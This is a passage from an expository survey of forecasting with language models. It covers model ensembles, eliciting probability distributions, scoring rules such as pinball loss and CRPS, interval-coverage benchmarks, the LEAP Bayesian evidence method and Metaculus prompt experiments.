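Using different models and giving them different evidence comes closer to what foxes do. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model. The survey notes that this experiment didn't measure whether the different models' errors were less alike. In another experiment it describes, giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same material.

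A comparison with prediction markets suggests that a plain average of forecasts leaves out a lot. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the mean forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of the market price (lower is better), even after the researchers allowed for the market's ability to keep updating. They note that earlier work found such groups about as accurate as a panel of people who each answered separately. Their explanation is that traders bring different knowledge and respond to each other through the price, whereas each model answered once, without seeing the other forecasts.

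Averaging several runs of one model is therefore a poor substitute for combining different lines of reasoning. It mostly removes noise around a view the runs share, which is worth doing but takes only a handful of runs. A developer who already has five runs would probably gain more from adding a model that makes different errors, or from a search into why the runs disagree, than from five more runs of the same prompt.

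## Asking for a distribution instead of a verdict

Averaging several forecasts can't add a possibility that they all leave out. Another remedy is to ask the model for a *distribution* instead of a verdict, so that it spreads probability over the whole range of outcomes. How much this helps depends on whether the model ignored the other outcomes or considered them without reporting them.

### A forecast with two stories

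Suppose there is a 60% chance that the central bank's policy holds and inflation next year is 2–3%, and a 40% chance that an energy shock raises it to 6–7%. A forecaster who tells only the first story might give 2–3% as a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, but this range has only a 60% chance of containing it. The interval is far too narrow even if everything the forecaster believes about monetary policy is correct.

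Another forecaster knows both stories but has to describe them with a single bell curve. Its mean is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 4.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The curve peaks at 4.1% and puts 54% of its probability between 3% and 6%, a range that inflation never ends up in under either story. Its 90% interval, about 0.8% to 7.4%, always contains the true value, so someone who checked only the interval would call this forecaster too cautious and overlook the misplaced probability.

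The table shows what five methods could produce from a forecaster who believes both stories and considers every value within each range equally likely.

| Method | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| Stated probability that inflation will exceed 4% | 40% |
| Counting repeated answers, if each names the likelier range | 2–3%, every time |
| Probabilities over listed outcomes | 60% for 2–3%, 40% for 6–7% |
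| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 2.2%, 2.8% and 6.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 4.1% and 2 points |

### Scores for distributions

*Pinball loss* scores a single quantile, which is a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability $\tau$. The 90th percentile, for example, is the quantile for $\tau = 0.9$. If the forecast is $q$ and the outcome is $y$,

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

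When a 90th-percentile forecast is scored, each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.1. In this simplified example, inflation is exactly 2.5% if policy holds and 6.5% after a shock. The one-story forecaster puts the 90th percentile at 3%, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if policy holds and 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 after a shock, or 1.29 on average. With the 90th percentile at 6.5%, the loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 if policy holds and zero after a shock, or 0.24 on average.

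The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The last term is 1 when $x$ is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the squared error on the question "Will inflation be at most $x$?", summed over every possible $x$. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, according to a formula in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026). *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) lists it as strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

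| Forecast | CRPS if inflation is 2.5% | CRPS if it is 6.5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of 2.5% | 0 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Bell curve centred on 4.1% | 0.95 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 60% for 2.5%, 40% for 6.5% | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |

In the last row, $F$ is 0.6 from 2.5% to 6.5%. After a shock it should have been 0 across those four percentage points, so the score is 0.6² × 4 = 1.44. The two-story forecast has the best average score, but the one-story forecast scores perfectly 60% of the time. Over a short run of quiet years, the one-story forecast would look best despite having the worst average.

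For a 90% interval, the *interval score* adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. The interval 2–3% scores 1 if policy holds and 71 after a shock, for an average of 29, while the interval 2–7% scores 5 in both cases. A forecaster therefore can't do well by making every interval very wide or very narrow.

### One probability, or a count of answers

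The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability of an event, such as inflation above 4%. This changes only how the model reports its view. A single probability can be perfectly calibrated and still omit a lot, because a forecaster who expects either 2.5% or 6.5% inflation and one who expects something close to 4% could both give a probability of 40%. Asking about several thresholds would distinguish the two forecasters, but the answers may be inconsistent with each other.

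A researcher can instead ask the same question many times, have the model name one outcome each time, and count the answers. The counts depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Suppose the question is about inflation, and the model has a 60% chance of answering "2–3%" at the standard temperature of 1. At 0.5 it will give that answer 69% of the time, and at 0 it will always do so, although its underlying forecast hasn't changed.

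Counting works badly for many post-trained models even at the standard temperature, because training has narrowed their answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model that was supposed to vary its answers produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), fine-tuning can make models match target distributions more closely, including kinds that weren't in the training data. But tests of this skill often state the right proportions in the prompt, whereas a forecaster has to work them out.

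Counting answers across runs, like asking for a probability, doesn't change the model's view of a question. But if each run does its own research, the count can reveal real differences between runs, since one may find evidence of a coming shock that another misses.

### Probabilities over listed outcomes

Researchers can also ask a model for the probabilities of several outcomes in one answer and instruct it to make them add up to 1. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) used this method to study which destinations a model predicts different travellers will choose. Reading token probabilities or sampling repeatedly wasn't feasible at that scale. The researchers wanted reproducible answers with a consistent structure. They point out that this is a different aim from calibration; a model could give the same wrong distribution every time.

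If the researcher writes the list, it may change the model's underlying estimate as well as the one it reports. An option labelled "6–7%, after an energy shock" introduces the second story, which the model might not have produced on its own. But the researcher can only write that option if they already know about the shock.

In verbalized sampling, the model itself lists several possible answers and gives each a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then picks one of the jokes at random. The method aims to recover the variety lost when a model always gives its most typical answer. A forecasting version could ask for five ways inflation might develop next year, with a probability for each.

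Asking for a distribution may lead a model to consider outcomes it would otherwise have ignored, but the model might also write five versions of the same story, all ending near 2.5%. Splitting an unlikely outcome into several detailed routes can cause the opposite error by inflating its probability, as in Tetlock's exercise on Canada. A forecast built from a list can therefore depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities.

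### Percentiles, or a mean and a standard deviation

For a numeric question, a model can give values for several percentiles, and a program can join them into a *cumulative curve* showing the probability that the outcome will be at most each value. The curve can represent two separate stories only if the model gives enough percentiles. In the inflation example, joining the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles with straight lines puts 31% of the probability in the empty range between 3% and 6%. Using every tenth percentile reduces that to 9%.

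*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates the percentiles of a model's possible answers from its internal activity, without asking the model for them. The researchers trained a predictor to do this using pinball loss. They chose percentiles over a standard curve because the answers may cluster around several values. The predictor learns from the model's own answers, not from real outcomes, so it will miss the energy shock if those answers never include it.

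Asking for a mean and a standard deviation is simpler, and a program can turn them into a bell curve. Metaculus reports that one winner of its autumn 2025 bot tournament had success after switching from percentiles to this format. That is one developer's experience, but it's plausible, since many quantities have a single most likely region and two numbers leave less room for mistakes than a long list. A developer quoted in Metaculus's spring 2026 collection of advice tried making every bell curve wider but gave up because it hurt calibration in the tails. Widening doesn't help in the inflation example either, because it moves probability beyond both stories and still leaves some in the gap between them.

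Both formats mainly change how a model reports its forecast. A request for the 95th percentile might also lead a model to generate reasons inflation could rise that high, but there is little evidence that this improves its forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for a prediction interval and then a single probability. The Brier score improved by 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

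### How often stated intervals contain the truth

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numeric questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025.

Every model's intervals were too narrow. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained the truth 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%, close to the 60% for the forecaster who tells only one story about inflation. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain gaps this large. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

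Two changes to the set-up affected coverage, the share of intervals that contained the truth:

| Change | Model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the 90% level in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 68% → 75% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% → 74% |
| Raising reasoning effort from low to high | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% → 73% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% → 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% → 65% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 77% → 76% |

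Naming the confidence level gives the model no new information about the question, so it probably changes only the range it reports. Ranges that contain the truth 67% of the time don't show that a model is miscalibrated if it didn't give them as 90% intervals. For three of the four models, more reasoning led to intervals that contained the truth more often, which is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning commits a model to one account.

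Missing stories are probably not the only cause of the narrow intervals. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most had coverage below 65% when it was above 100,000. Models may have trouble judging the scale of large numbers, or those questions may be harder. Some misses could also have happened because the model failed to find a fact. For example, one sample question is about an annual climate finance commitment that governments had already agreed to in November 2024.

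Coverage was 86% on questions where a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% where it went on for five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because the models kept searching on harder questions, which would distinguish it from the similar pattern among Tetlock's hedgehogs, who did worse with more knowledge. Their explanation fits the finding that giving models the search tool generally improved coverage.

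Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found an even larger gap on estimation questions answered in powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The 99% confidence intervals from several small models contained the right answer about 65% of the time. The researchers also built intervals for GPT-4o mini from its token probabilities, adding the most probable answers until their combined probability reached the requested confidence level.

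| Requested level | Coverage of written intervals | Coverage using token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities evidently reflected some uncertainty that the written intervals left out, so part of the overconfidence came from reporting. Despite their extra coverage, the intervals from token probabilities had a worse interval score than the written ones at the 90% level, though they had a better one at the two higher levels.

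Epstein and colleagues propose a *perception tunnel* to explain why coverage hardly rises with the requested level. They suppose that on each attempt a model uses only a random slice of its full distribution and treats that slice as the whole. In the inflation example, a slice holding 60% of the probability could include only the story in which the policy holds. If the theory is right, a researcher can build a better 90% interval by asking for one many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. This would work only if some attempts included the shock. The flat coverage fits the theory, but it would also appear if a model largely ignored the requested level.

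Their most effective correction was *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to widen intervals:

1. Collect a model's intervals for questions with known answers.
2. Measure how far each answer fell outside its interval.
3. Find the extra width that would have covered the desired share of answers.
4. Add that width to both ends of every new interval.

This brought coverage close to the requested levels and more than halved the interval score at 99%. But it changes only the reported interval, requires a record of similar questions, and doesn't show whether the missing scenario lies above or below the original interval. For example, widening a 2–3% interval equally on both sides until it reaches 7% would also extend it down to −2%.

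### Judging the evidence one item at a time

A model that reads all the evidence together can fit it into one account before giving any probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, prevent this by having the model judge each piece of evidence separately and leaving the final forecast to a formula. Their method works as follows:

1. An agent collects articles and other evidence about a question.
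2. The system sets a prior, either from historical data or by asking the model for a forecast without showing it any evidence.
3. The model sees one item of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports or opposes each outcome.
4. A fixed table turns these judgments into *likelihoods*, the probability of seeing the evidence if each outcome were true.
5. The system groups items that come from the same source and keeps one from each group.
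6. A program combines the prior and the likelihoods by Bayes' rule.

For a question with one correct option, the basic calculation is

$$P(k \mid e_1,\ldots,e_n) \propto P_0(k)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid k)$$

where $P_0(k)$ is the prior probability of option $k$ and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the items of evidence. The output is a distribution over all the options. Anyone can remove one item and recalculate to see how much it mattered.

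The method requires comparing how well the evidence fits each alternative, a step people tend to skip when they explain an outcome. But the model supplies only rough labels, which the table converts to numbers. On questions where several options can be true, "strong support" normally means that the evidence is 85% likely if the option is true and 15% likely if it is false. A 30% chance that a government will fall then rises to 71%. In the earlier example of a cabinet quarrel, the right answer was 33%, because quarrels were nearly as common in governments that survived. If the model labels the quarrel "strong support" because it fits the story, LEAP's forecast will be too high, the same mistake a person would make.

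In tests with fixed evidence, LEAP still did much better than a single prompt containing everything. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 mini on a sample of 60 tasks.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
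| **LEAP** | **0.206** | **0.088** |

The prior was essential, since without it LEAP did worse than the single prompt. But the prior wasn't enough by itself, because adding it to the single prompt helped only a little. Grouping mattered because several articles quoting one report would otherwise count as several pieces of evidence.

LEAP reduced overconfidence by 13 percentage points on questions a week ahead and by 23 points on questions 60 days ahead. Tetlock's hedgehogs also did worst on long-range forecasts. LEAP could also be more confident than the single prompt. On the winner of a rugby championship, the single prompt's favourite was Portugal at 33%, while LEAP gave 80% to Georgia, which won.

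These calibration figures come from one model and fewer than 60 questions, because the measure doesn't cover the sample's numeric tasks. Fewer than half of the 347 tasks in the full set were forecasts, and the rest were research puzzles with known answers. LEAP improved accuracy for all five models tested on the full set but improved the Brier score for only three.

Numeric questions expose a weakness. LEAP represents the prior and every item of evidence as bell curves, and combining them gives another bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies

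$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The centres of the curves don't appear in this formula, so conflicting evidence narrows the forecast as much as agreeing evidence. Suppose one report points to inflation of 2.5% and another to 6.5%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring the prior, the combined curve is centred on 4.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Its 90% interval, 3.3% to 5.7%, excludes both reports' figures. A forecaster could avoid this by using LEAP to choose between "policy holds" and "energy shock", then giving each outcome its own range.

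Most quantities in the tests probably didn't have two such separate outcomes, and LEAP improved a version of the CRPS for all five models. But in the one numeric case that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the single prompt did better. Apple's share price peaked at $249.41 on the day in question. The single prompt gave a forecast of $249.00 with an 80% interval of $245.50 to $253.50, while LEAP gave $250.16 with an interval nearly twice as wide.

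LEAP changes the system's forecast as well as how the system reports it. The language model itself is unchanged, but it no longer gives a final probability.

### Base rates, Bayes' rule and a bonus for certainty

Developers have also tried to get the benefits of a prior and step-by-step updating by adding a few sentences to a prompt. In their first study, Schoenegger and colleagues used one prompt to elicit the historical frequency of similar events before the details of the case. This could change a forecast by making the model use information it would otherwise have neglected. The Brier score improved by 0.011, but this was significant only in the simpler of their two analyses. Prompting for several groups of similar events improved the score by only 0.004, which wasn't significant in either analysis.

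The "Bayesian" prompt, one of the two worst in that study, told the model to start with a prior and write a new probability after each piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating without performing it. The models may also have counted overlapping evidence several times, an error that LEAP prevents by grouping such evidence. LEAP uses Bayes' theorem successfully, but a program does the multiplication without showing the model a running total.

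Another prompt directly pressured models to be decisive by offering a $100 tip for a "perfect forecast" of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing for 50%. The forecasts' average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 to 16.0 points, and the Brier score got worse by 0.006, which wasn't significant. The models became slightly more extreme without becoming more accurate, as the hypothesis predicts. They were all from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

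Wilson's *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* describes how Metaculus used a program to search for better prompts. The program wrote 25 prompts, tested them on 112 questions, and combined or altered the best ones until it had tried 100. It then tested the best prompts on 230 other questions. The score measured how close the forecasts were to the Metaculus community's, so prompts could be tested before the events had happened. Always answering 50% scored 0, and copying the community scored 38.8.

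| Model | Metaculus's usual prompt | Better of the two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on opposing teams attacking and defending a forecast. The same prompts made DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 worse. Metaculus later used an optimised GPT-4.1 prompt in its autumn 2025 tournament, where that prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, compared with 4.71 for the usual prompt. The earlier gain had evidently come from agreeing with the community in a way that didn't carry over to real outcomes. In both rounds of these experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than the usual prompt, although there were few of them.

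Evidence from tournament bots is no clearer. Among the autumn 2025 prize winners, rigorous use of base rates correlated at 0.38 with a bot's score. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.02. One spring developer called base rates the "single biggest lever", but that developer's bot calculated a rate for each type of question and limited how far the model could move from it, rather than just mentioning base rates in a prompt.

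### One scenario for yes and one for no

Metaculus has used roughly the same prompt for its own bots since 2024. The model has to describe one scenario that leads to "No" and one that leads to "Yes" before it gives a probability, and doing so may change its estimate.

Metaculus hasn't published a test of this feature alone. Wilson's experiments used the usual prompt as the baseline, but the alternatives differed from it in many ways at once. Testing the feature would require deleting the two scenario instructions, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the calibration of the two versions on resolved questions.

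The closest test is Schoenegger and colleagues' "premortem" prompt, which has the model explain how the event came about and then how it failed to happen. The prompt improved the Brier score slightly, but not significantly. It also set both scenarios a year in the future, although the questions resolved within weeks, so the result may understate what a better-worded version could do. In the spring survey, bots that used scenario analysis scored slightly lower than others (a correlation of −0.10, also not significant).

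Metaculus's prompt doesn't include a step for estimating how likely each scenario is. For the inflation question, it would probably lead the model to describe the energy shock, but the model would still have to estimate whether the shock's chance is 40% or 4%, and two equally vivid paragraphs wouldn't help with that.
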